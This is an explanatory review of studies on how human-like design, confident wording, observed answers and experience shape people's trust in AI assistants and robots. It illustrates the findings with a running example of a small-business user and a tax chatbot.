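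Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested three features at once. Their 1,256 participants asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or a label such as "bot#156", and wrote in a friendly or a procedural style. The 2×2×2 design allows the effect of each feature to be averaged over the other two. Participants rated the adviser's human-likeness from 1 to 7.

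| Feature | Human-like version | Machine-like version | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style of writing | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Picture | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The name had no effect on its own, and the picture's effect was at the edge of statistical significance. The adviser with all three human-like features scored 0.57 points higher than the one with none (d = 0.35). But no feature or combination of features significantly changed people's cognitive trust (in the adviser's competence and credibility) or affective trust (in its warmth and goodwill).

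In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to talk to different versions of a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and varying response times. It was warm and empathetic, and it asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. People rated the more human-like one 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale (d of about 0.32), but not significantly higher for intelligence or competence.

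Participants also played a game in which they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. They gave almost the same amount to both versions (d = 0.002), and a further test ruled out a difference as large as d = 0.2 in either direction. Effects did vary somewhat by country. For example, some human-like versions raised self-reported trust in Brazil and lowered it in Japan, but these results are tentative because only about 100 people per country saw each version.

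This is strong evidence that a friendly design doesn't raise every kind of trust, but weaker evidence about perceived competence. The conversations were about everyday subjects such as food, so people had little chance to judge whether the chatbot was right. Entrusting points to a partner in a game also tests trust in the partner's goodwill more than in its knowledge. And in an earlier survey by the same team, 90 percent of 1,100 people rated the model as at least somewhat intelligent, which may leave little room for a friendlier design to raise the rating.

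### Warmth, fluency and confident tone

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tried to separate the effects of warmth, competence and empathy. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal amounts of each quality. Of their 115 participants, 58 talked to chatbots that varied in warmth and competence. The other 57 talked to chatbots that varied in cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). Each person had two interactions with each of the nine combinations of levels, for a total of more than 2,000 interactions across the study. The topics were biology, American history, healthy living and relationships.

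The table shows how much people's ratings rose, on seven-point scales, when a quality went from minimal to maximal.

| Quality | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Competence | not significant | 2.31 | 3.02 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | not significant | not significant |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed. People can therefore trust an assistant without finding it human-like. However, a chatbot told to show minimal competence probably gave worse answers. If so, people were right to trust it less, and the large effect of competence reflects good judgment rather than overattribution.

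If the warm chatbot knew no more than the cold one, its manner alone raised its ratings for trust and usefulness by about half a point. Nearly all of this gain came between minimal and medium warmth, and trust did not differ significantly between medium and maximal warmth. A cold manner may therefore make an assistant seem less useful, while extra friendliness adds little if the assistant is already polite.

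This may partly explain why Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no effect on perceived competence, if their plain chatbot was neutral rather than cold. The designs also differed. Kadambi and colleagues' participants tried nine versions in a row, and comparison tends to make differences stand out. Most people use an assistant with one manner and have nothing to compare it with.

Fluency is harder to test because nearly all current assistants write fluently. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' survey, 32 percent of people mentioned the flow of the conversation when they explained what made a chatbot seem human or not, and 22.5 percent mentioned how fast it replied. Only 9 percent mentioned intelligence. These answers suggest that fluency affects how human an assistant seems, but they don't show whether it also makes the assistant seem more accurate.

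Confident wording affects perceived accuracy more directly. Steyvers and colleagues' experiments showed that people have much less confidence in an answer that begins "I am not sure." A fair test has to separate wording from accuracy, because an assistant may sound surer when it is right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) does this by randomly assigning the tone of each explanation, whether or not the explanation contains an error. The hedged version uses words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral version "likely" and "suggests", and the confident version "definitely" and "without doubt". The researchers also checked that changing the tone didn't affect other features, such as length.

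*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates how often users would rely on wrong answers that sound confident. People relied on 65 percent of confidently worded answers, on average across languages, and the study multiplies this figure by how often a model is confidently wrong. If a model gave confident wrong answers to 15 percent of questions, users would rely on one about 10 percent of the time (0.65 × 0.15), which is close to the study's figure for GPT-4o. This calculation assumes that people are as likely to accept confident wrong answers as confident right ones. The true figure is lower if they can spot some of the errors, and it would also be lower for a newer model that makes fewer mistakes.

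Deleting words like "definitely" would not be enough to make an assistant sound less sure because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, people also take plain statements as confident. "The return is due on the 30th" contains no confident words, but a user would be unlikely to read it as a guess.

### The number of functions displayed

An assistant can also seem more capable because it appears to do more things. Mao, Shi and colleagues tested this with 270 American Reddit users in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026). Participants installed a browser extension that showed an AI panel beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. Some saw a panel that only summarised the post, while others saw one that also tagged the topic and checked the facts. The researchers had prepared the text in advance, so everyone with the same version saw the same output.

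Agreement with statements such as "This AI assistant performs multiple tasks" was clearly higher when people saw three functions (a standardised effect of 0.40). This belief was correct, because that version did perform more tasks. The test for overattribution is whether people also thought the assistant was more intelligent. On Godspeed's five perceived-intelligence items, the standardised effect was 0.13 (p = 0.043). But the researchers had tested twelve effects, and a few of those can look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.172, too high to count as reliable evidence. Showing three functions also had no reliable effect on trust in the assistant's ability, and adding a short rationale for the outputs did not raise perceived intelligence.

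The number of functions may still have an effect. The estimate corresponds to a d of about 0.25, or roughly a fifth of a point on the five-point scale. The team chose its sample size to detect effects about twice as large, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of this size. Participants also saw the panel beside only one post. Someone who uses an assistant every day for letters, code and recipes might draw broader conclusions about what it can do.

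### Seeming human, seeming competent and being trusted

The correlations between ratings look much stronger than these randomised effects. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, ratings of human-likeness correlated at 0.39 with cognitive trust and 0.59 with affective trust. They conclude that a human-like impression raises trust and so makes people see less risk in the adviser's recommendation. But the same people gave all these ratings in one sitting, and the randomly assigned features did not significantly change trust.

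The two results conflict less than they seem to. The friendly writing style raised human-likeness by only 0.29 points. If the whole correlation between human-likeness and cognitive trust were causal, that increase would raise cognitive trust by about 0.06 points on a seven-point scale. With 1,256 participants, chance alone typically produces differences of about 0.05 points, so the experiment could neither reliably detect an effect that small nor rule it out. Either way, changing the adviser's style would barely change how competent people thought it was.

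Cohn and colleagues found the same pattern. People who rated the simulated model as more human-like also rated it as much more trustworthy. Adding a voice made the model seem more human-like but did not significantly change how trustworthy people rated it.

Studies that measure perceived intelligence and human-likeness separately find that perceived intelligence better predicts trust in the assistant's ability. In Mao and colleagues' data, the standardised association between the two was 0.65. After they accounted for perceived intelligence, human-likeness had almost no association with trust in ability (0.02), though it was still associated with the belief that the assistant had the user's interests at heart (0.34). The 0.65 association is partly due to overlap between the measures, since "intelligent" and "has the expertise needed" describe nearly the same belief.

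In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on scales from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged 59 for the ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and 12 for the ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The study also measured what participants did. They answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's choice.

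When the advice disagreed with them, participants switched 58 percent of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points on the scale. Those who attributed more experience to it switched somewhat less often. The study also found strong evidence that people who think ChatGPT is conscious do not follow more of its advice. They did say they trusted it more in general, so a study that measured only self-reported trust would have reached the opposite conclusion.

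The advice came from earlier participants and was right 62 percent of the time, about as often as participants' own first answers. Participants who happened to get better advice did not follow more of it or think ChatGPT was more intelligent, so opinions of ChatGPT seem to have come from something other than the advice. Those opinions may have been fair, since the real ChatGPT would probably have done better on such questions, but they poorly reflected the quality of the advice participants received.

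These results do not show that raising perceived intelligence makes people follow more advice, because Colombatto and colleagues did not vary perceived intelligence. People who rarely question a computer might both rate it as intelligent and accept its answers. But the results are evidence against the idea that people follow an assistant's advice because they think it has feelings. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion could matter more in advice about relationships.

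### Removing human-like features

Designers who want to lower inflated opinions of an assistant could make it less human-like. The experiments on adding human-like features also show what to expect from removing them, because they included versions without those features. Removing the voice should make answers seem somewhat less accurate, while removing the name should have almost no effect. Even removing all the features that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested would probably not change most people's opinion of the chatbot's competence.

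A lower opinion of an assistant is not necessarily more accurate, so researchers again need to measure separately how often people follow correct and incorrect advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports both rates for ASHAs, community health workers in India, who received advice from chatbots with different personas. On fairly clear-cut cases, they followed 85 percent of correct advice and 59 percent of incorrect advice across all chatbots. With a chatbot that presented itself as a friend, they followed 90 percent of incorrect advice, significantly more than with a neutral one (p = 0.025).

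The study also reports a gap of −15 points between the two rates for the friend, so the health workers must have followed only about 75 percent of its correct advice. They therefore did worse with the friend on both rates. If this result is right, replacing the friendly persona with a neutral one would improve people's judgment as well as make them more cautious. But the gap for the friend was not significantly different from the gap for the neutral chatbot (p = 0.095), so the result needs to be tested again with more people.

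Another approach is to change how people think of the assistant rather than the assistant itself. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed American adults a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, while a fourth group saw no video (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*). In the first experiment, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos did not lead people to credit the models with fewer.

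In a second experiment, with 604 people, the machine video did make viewers less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. This is more useful than a general drop in reliance, because a contradiction is a good reason to check an answer. The video would not have helped Rosa, though, since Tally gave the wrong filing deadline without contradicting itself.

Cohn and colleagues recommend that designers consider alternatives to "I", though their own results give little reason to expect this to help much. They also suggest using a voice only when the model is likely to be right. The voice would then help users tell which answers are likely to be accurate, instead of making every answer seem better. The researchers did not test this, and users would first have to learn that an answer without a voice is less likely to be right.

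## How users generalise from a few answers

A user's opinion of an assistant also depends on the answers it has already given. Suppose Rosa asks Tally how to depreciate a van the firm bought halfway through the year, and Tally's answer matches her accountant's. She may then expect Tally to know when the sales-tax return is due. That inference would be sensible about the accountant, because people who understand depreciation usually know the filing deadlines too. But Tally gets 81 percent of tax rules right and only 60 percent of deadlines, so the inference leads Rosa to expect too much.

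### Why the inference works for people

Dreyfuss and Raux use what they call the Ability Model to describe how people judge one another. In this model, each person has a single level of ability in a field, and each task has a level of difficulty. More able people do at least as well on every task, and everyone does worse on harder tasks. School tests rely on similar assumptions to estimate how proficient students are.

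Suppose a strong bookkeeper gets 95 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones right, while a weak one gets 70 and 20 percent. Rosa thinks a new colleague is equally likely to be strong or weak. She then sees the colleague answer one question.

| What Rosa sees | Chance that the colleague is strong |
|---|---|
| Easy question, right answer | 58% |
| Hard question, right answer | 75% |
| Easy question, wrong answer | 14% |
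| Hard question, wrong answer | 33% |

Someone judging another person's ability learns most from a success on a hard question or a failure on an easy one. This reasoning fails for a language model if the questions people find hard are not the ones the model gets wrong. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, people raised their expectations of ChatGPT more after it solved a hard school mathematics problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one. But ChatGPT was about equally accurate on both kinds.

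Exams rely on the same reasoning. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a test designed for people validly tests a model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Otherwise a model can answer the questions correctly without understanding the concept. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers, too, may wrongly expect a model whose answers resemble people's on one task to resemble them on related tasks. The resemblance may not extend to those tasks if, for example, the model's training data included the original one.

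### From beliefs to the choice of questions

An unfounded expectation does most harm when it leads someone to use a model for the wrong task. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, provide a framework for studying this. A user starts with a belief b(x | f), the probability that model f will answer question x correctly. The user then sees the model's answer to another question, x′, and may revise the belief:

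change in belief = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Vafa and colleagues call the rule that connects observed answers to new beliefs the *human generalisation function*. Users then decide what to ask, for example by using the model only for questions it seems at least 90 percent likely to get right. The model's performance in use is

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions that are x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary benchmark fixes the questions in advance. Here they depend on what the user believes about the model.

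Vafa and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B answers questions on arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly, but not on single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Suppose two users each have 30 questions of each kind. The one using A works out that it can only do arithmetic. The one using B concludes that it can do all three kinds of mathematics, because a person who knew multivariable calculus almost certainly could.

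| | Model A, used for arithmetic | Model B, used for everything | Model B, used only where it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Correct answers | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Score | 100% | 67% | 100% |

Model B scores 67 percent even though it can do everything A can. In principle, describing where B fails could move its user from the middle column to the last one.

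A lower score does not always mean that the user is worse off. B's user gets 60 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, while A's user gets 30 correct answers and none wrong. If a correct answer is worth $1, B is worth more than A as long as a wrong answer costs less than $1. If a wrong answer costs $5, B's user loses $90 overall. Overestimating a versatile model may therefore do little harm to someone looking for ideas, but a great deal to someone filing a tax return.

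Vafa and colleagues also prove that if one model can do everything another can but still makes some mistakes, some way of choosing questions gives the better model the lower score, provided the weaker model gets at least one question right. The proof pairs a question that the better model gets wrong with one that the weaker model gets right. It shows that such a reversal is possible, but not that real users often choose questions this badly.

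### What people infer from one answer

To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey with 16,347 questions from 79 tasks. Of these tasks, 57 came from MMLU, the test that Steyvers and colleagues also used, and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection designed to be difficult for language models. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

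For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and selected more of those pairs. They collected 18,972 examples. Because of this selection, the examples show how people generalise, but not how often they do so after an arbitrary answer.

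BERT predicted with an AUC of 0.81 whether a belief would change, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the observed answer was correct. So people's inferences depend in predictable ways on the content of the questions. Wrong answers also seem to change beliefs more than correct ones do. On random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46 percent chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a correct one. One respondent explained a judgment by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

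Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalise between subjects whose skills they think go together, such as mathematics and physics, but not between mathematics and literature. These results are evidence against the idea that one impressive answer convinces people that a model can do anything.

People may expect an AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every 12 questions, they estimated how many another person or an AI had got right, and two-thirds of them then saw the true score. The researchers had matched the AI's accuracy on each topic to people's, but participants who saw the scores still expected the AI's results on different topics to be much more closely related than a person's.

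This produced underestimates as well as overestimates. When the AI was weak overall, participants lowered their expectations for all four topics after the first round, including mathematics and video games, where they had already underestimated it. The models were primitive by current standards, so the results are evidence of how people reason but don't indicate how wrong they would be today.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether respondents generalise more accurately about people than about models, using high-school chemistry and simple logic puzzles. People were right more often than the models when respondents expected a correct answer, and wrong more often when respondents expected a wrong one. Respondents knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which, so this difference must come from how people and models perform, not from preconceptions about AI.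 However, the human answers came from only 15 people and covered two subjects.

### Did people misjudge larger models more?

The best-known result from Vafa and colleagues' paper is that larger models did worse where mistakes were serious. They compared eight models, from the small Alpaca to OpenAI's GPT-4. For each question, a model scored *b* if it was right and α(1 − *b*) if it was wrong, where *b* is the user's estimated belief that it would be right. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers. They averaged these scores, divided by the highest average the model could have reached, and linked each α to how confident a user would need to be before using the model.

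| Confidence needed | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50 percent level and the worst at the 99 percent level, but the gap at 99 percent is small and the scores come from samples of 500 question pairs. At 99 percent, a wrong answer has 99 times the weight of a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on users' confidence in the wrong answers. The scores imply that this confidence averaged about 61 percent for Alpaca and 62 or 63 percent for GPT-4.

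The score also doesn't account for how many mistakes a model makes. Suppose one model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and users have 62 percent confidence in those wrong answers, while another gets 65 wrong and users have 61 percent confidence in them. If users accept answers in proportion to their confidence, they accept about 19 wrong answers from the first model and 40 from the second. The first model still gets the lower score at the 99 percent level.

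BERT estimated the beliefs, applying the same pattern of reactions to every model. GPT-4 would have answered the observed question correctly more often than a weak model, and this raised the estimated confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones. The result is reasonable evidence that success can create false confidence, but it does not show that GPT-4's users would have accepted more wrong answers. All eight models are now obsolete, so their ranking is only of historical interest.

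### Choosing between a person and an AI

Dreyfuss and Raux observed people's choices directly. Their 117 participants repeatedly assigned mathematics problems to either a person or an AI, and learned each time whether the one they had picked succeeded. People answered 78 percent of easy problems and 23 percent of hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66 percent of both correctly. After 60 such decisions, participants chose who should do ten more problems of each kind.

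The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI. When the AI had a name, typed out its answers and was described in human terms, 34 percent of participants gave it everything, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box". With the human-like version, 55 percent made the best choice, compared with 73 percent with the black box (p = 0.046).

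Some participants thus seem to have inferred from the AI's success on hard problems that it must also be better at easy ones, and they did so less when the AI seemed less human. Earlier studies of human-like design mostly measured whether a design raised people's overall opinion of an assistant, but a design could leave that opinion unchanged and still affect how people generalise from one task to another.

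The same habit can make people reject a good assistant. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents useless answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot whose answers are mostly very useful. Some saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others saw equally useless answers that were further from the subject. Afterwards, 49 percent of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent of the second.

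### How uneven current models are

No one appears to have repeated Vafa and colleagues' survey with models from 2025 or 2026. But recent tests show that models still fail at tasks people find easy, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier" of AI. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that require no special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions, to show whether a model that answers one version correctly also answers the others correctly.

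On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. They averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and related versions. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best result on this stricter measure, 92.4 percent, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Someone who asks one of these questions once can expect a correct answer about 97 percent of the time. The 86 percent figure is lower because it requires every answer to be correct across the repeats and variants. Part of the drop would occur even if errors were independent, since a model with 97 percent accuracy would then get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. But the lower figure matters to someone who tests an assistant once and then relies on it. After one correct answer, there is still roughly an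 11 percent chance of a mistake somewhere among the repeats and variants, because 86 divided by 97 is about 0.89.

These rates probably exaggerate how often the best models fail at easy tasks in general. The test included an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd. Also, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, found consistent weaknesses in this area too. If Rosa has seen Tally answer typed questions well, she should be careful about assuming that it can read a photographed receipt.

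Users can also learn more from one correct answer with some models than with others. *EarthRecord* (2026) had models answer 226 questions about satellite images three times each. Its counts imply that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right on one attempt, it was right on another attempt at the same question 98 percent of the time. For GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model on this test, the figure was 64 percent. A user who got one correct answer from Luna would have learned little about whether it would answer the same question correctly again.

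Models may also differ from people in how they transfer what they learn. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people who encountered a new verb in active sentences could also handle it in passive ones, even without evidence of its meaning. Language models did consistently worse with the passive sentences.

### What remains unknown about users

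*Humanity's First Exam* measured how models perform but did not measure what people expect of them. It described inconsistent performance as likely to confuse and frustrate users, but did not test this. It selected questions on which a failure would seem surprising, and that selection relied on a judgment about users' expectations.

The size of any overestimate would depend on what researchers asked. A person who is certain that one of the five best models will answer a question from this test correctly overestimates it by only 2 to 4 points, but the overestimate rises to 14 points on average if the person is certain that it will get every repeat and variant right. Seeing the model miscount coffee mugs might instead lead someone to underestimate it and stop asking tax questions that it can answer well.

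In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that simple tasks would take them 43 seconds with AI, but the tasks took 86. Their predictions for working alone were much closer, at 99 seconds against an actual 94. People can therefore misjudge how useful AI is on simple tasks while judging themselves fairly well. But an assistant can be slow to use and still be accurate, and the study did not test whether people's predictions came from seeing AI succeed at harder work. To test that, researchers could ask people how likely a current model is to count mugs correctly, show them its solution to a difficult mathematics problem, and ask again.

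## Expectations, experience and differences between users

Most people have an opinion of an assistant before they ask it anything. It may come from films, advertising or a colleague's stories, and experience confirms or changes it. Robotics researchers study this by asking people to rate a robot's intelligence before and after they interact with it. A fall in the ratings shows that the robot disappointed people, but not which rating was more accurate.

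### How ratings change with experience

Tusseyeva and colleagues chose their 25 studies because each compared ratings before and after an interaction, across repeated sessions, or both. The table shows how many studies had each result. Some studies count more than once because their results differed between conditions.

| Comparison | Ratings rose | No significant change | Ratings fell |
|---|---|---|---|
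| Before and after an interaction | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Across repeated sessions | 3 | 9 | 1 |

In Tusseyeva and colleagues' review, the most common result was no significant change in people's ratings of a robot after interacting with it. The review's conclusion that ratings seem to fall contradicts its own counts. Where ratings did change, Tusseyeva and colleagues found that they tended to rise with commercial or recent robots and fall with custom-made or older ones. But only two studies found a fall, both from 2014, and one of them used Nao, a commercial robot that people in another study rated higher after interacting with it. The difference between types of robot is therefore too weak to predict how people will react to a new assistant.

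In the Nao study, the robot worked as a bartender, and people rated it as less intelligent after four rounds of drinks than before the first. They had probably expected too much, because it could handle only a narrow range of conversation. In three of the five studies where ratings rose, people first rated a motionless robot, then rated it again after it had given them directions, played a game with them or guided them along a route, so the rise is unsurprising.

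Repeated sessions can raise ratings even when the robot gets no better. In one experiment, a robot arm moved objects beside a person for four sessions of four minutes, using a different motion-planning program each time. Ratings rose significantly between the first and second sessions, although the researchers had balanced the order of the programs so that the robot was no better on average in the second. People may have learned to understand its movements, as Tusseyeva and colleagues suggest, or got used to it. Comparing ratings with performance would help to distinguish these explanations, but the review of 25 studies compares ratings only with earlier ratings. In nine of those studies, a hidden operator partly controlled the robot, so people were partly rating the operator.

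A bad session can make the next one look better. In another of the studies, people guided a robot towards an object by calling out "hot" or "cold". The robot responded to their words in the first and third rounds but wandered at random in the second. People rated it more intelligent in the third round than in the first, although it behaved the same way in both. Similarly, if one update made Tally worse for a month and the next fixed the problem, Rosa might think more highly of it than she did before the first update.

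### Following a robot that has just failed

The best-known evidence that people ignore a machine's failures is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and four colleagues at Georgia Tech. A robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, but did it badly for half of them. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which went into the wrong room and circled it twice. Participants then filled in a survey and read an article while artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm.

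When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted door they had come in by. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had just seen it perform poorly. With only 13 people, this result is compatible with a true rate as low as 75 percent, which would still be high.

The team used the other 16 of its 42 volunteers to explore different failures, so each group was small. An experimenter told several people that the robot had broken down, and they followed it anyway. Some people stopped following it, but only when it made mistakes during the emergency itself. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

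Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, concluded that people seem to think robots know more than they do and never make mistakes. That would be overattribution of competence, but the experiment measured only reliance. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several other explanations from the team's paper. Participants may not have felt in danger, or may have followed the robot to be polite or because they thought the experiment required it. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do. The researchers also suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. And because the smoke was in the hallway the participants had come through, another exit may have looked safer even without the robot's recommendation.

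Participants may also have seen the two tasks as unrelated. A robot that can't find a meeting room might still have the building's fire plan in its memory. It worried the researchers that people still believed in the robot's stated purpose after it made mistakes in a related task, but this belief wouldn't be absurd.

A later experiment confirms that people readily follow such robots. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during a study with 112 people, and 95 percent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. The result doesn't show that they would have followed it after seeing it fail.

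### Abandoning a system after an error

Other people give up on an AI too soon. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* defines algorithm aversion as preferring human judgment after seeing an AI make errors, even when the AI does better than people on average. Suppose Tally assigns 90 percent of expenses to the right category and Rosa, working alone, gets 85 percent right. If she sees Tally make one mistake and goes back to categorizing expenses herself, 15 in every 100 will be wrong instead of 10.

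Whether this is unreasonable depends on how much she already knows about Tally. Her expectation can be treated as a record of *a* correct answers and *b* wrong ones. After one more wrong answer, it becomes

expected accuracy = a / (a + b + 1)

If Rosa is new to Tally, her expectation of 90 percent might carry no more weight than a record of 9 correct answers and 1 wrong one. One more error lowers it to 9/11, or 82 percent, which is below her own accuracy. If she has seen 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, one more error lowers it only to 90/101, or 89 percent, and she should keep using Tally. Going back to manual work after that error is therefore sensible for a new user but a mistake for an experienced one. It also stops the new user from finding out that Tally was the better choice.

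The harm an error could do matters too. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes SWORD, a combat robot that the military sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field because it had malfunctioned and moved unexpectedly. They may have been right not to use it, even if such faults were rare.

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) found that people were much more willing to abandon a robot in a simulation than in the smoke-filled building. Online participants had to escape two virtual mazes, and before each one they chose whether to use a robot guide. The robot either went straight to the exit, took a long detour or stopped in the wrong place, and it did the same in both mazes. In the first experiment, with 106 people, a fast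 escape earned a bonus of up to $1. In the second, 129 people imagined an emergency that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table covers people who used the robot in the first maze.

| | After the robot succeeded | After the robot failed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus: used it again | 83% | 70% |
| Bonus: said they trusted it | 80% | 40% |
| Emergency: used it again | 97% | about 50% |
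| Emergency: said they trusted it | 90% | about 35% |

In the emergency, people could distinguish fairly well between good and bad robots after a single experience. Those who abandoned a bad robot were right to do so, so they were not showing algorithm aversion. The instructions said that about half of people survived without a robot, while those with a bad one typically did not. With the bonus, the difference in use was only 13 points and not statistically significant, even though trust fell sharply. Of the 42 people who used a failed robot again, 20 said that they didn't trust it or that trust had played no part in their decision, and many were just curious.

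People can also follow a bad guide because they don't notice it is bad. Six people who returned to a failed robot in the bonus experiment hadn't realised that it performed poorly. In a pilot study, some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes on an endless search.

Several conditions could explain why everyone followed the robot through the smoke while half abandoned it in the virtual emergency:

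- The robot in the maze failed at the job it would do next. The robot in the building failed at a different one.
- People in the maze knew roughly how well they would do alone. People in the building had to guess whether the way they had come in was safe.
- People in the maze made their choice before the clock started. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that people in an emergency tend to react to a robot without considering its performance.

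The two studies differed in all these ways at once, so they can't show which condition matters most. If the first two matter, users would be most likely to stop using a chat assistant for tasks where they discover its mistakes and have another way to do the job. Rosa found out about the wrong deadline because the firm paid a fine, and she can look up the next deadline herself. An error in a tax rule might go unnoticed for years, and until she discovered it she would have no reason to stop asking the assistant.

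Errors can also lower people's opinion of a machine without changing what they do. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated a home robot as less competent when it was faulty, but more than half still followed its odd requests, such as pouring orange juice over a plant. In the paper's own experiment, a factory robot failed to pick up parts or gave wrong assembly instructions, and neither fault significantly affected its rated competence.

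### Which factors predict trust

Hancock and colleagues combined the results of studies on trust in robots published up to 2010. They calculated an average correlation (r) from ten studies and an average difference between experimental groups (d) from eleven others. The number of studies behind each figure is in brackets.

| Factor | r | d |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as its reliability | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
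| Robot's other attributes, such as human-likeness | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment, such as the task and the team | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Characteristics of the person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

Performance had the largest effect on trust, as it should, because reliable robots deserve more trust. The effect of other attributes is more worrying, since many of them are unrelated to whether a robot will succeed. But their correlation with trust was close to zero, so the two methods give different results for how much these attributes matter.

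The figures for personal characteristics are the least reliable. The d of −0.02 comes from two experiments, one that found almost no effect (0.01) and one that found a large negative effect (−0.88). Hancock and colleagues warned that the small averages may reflect a lack of research rather than a lack of influence. They found that nearly all the studies measured trust only once, with a questionnaire after an interaction. They called for research comparing people's perceptions with what robots can actually do.

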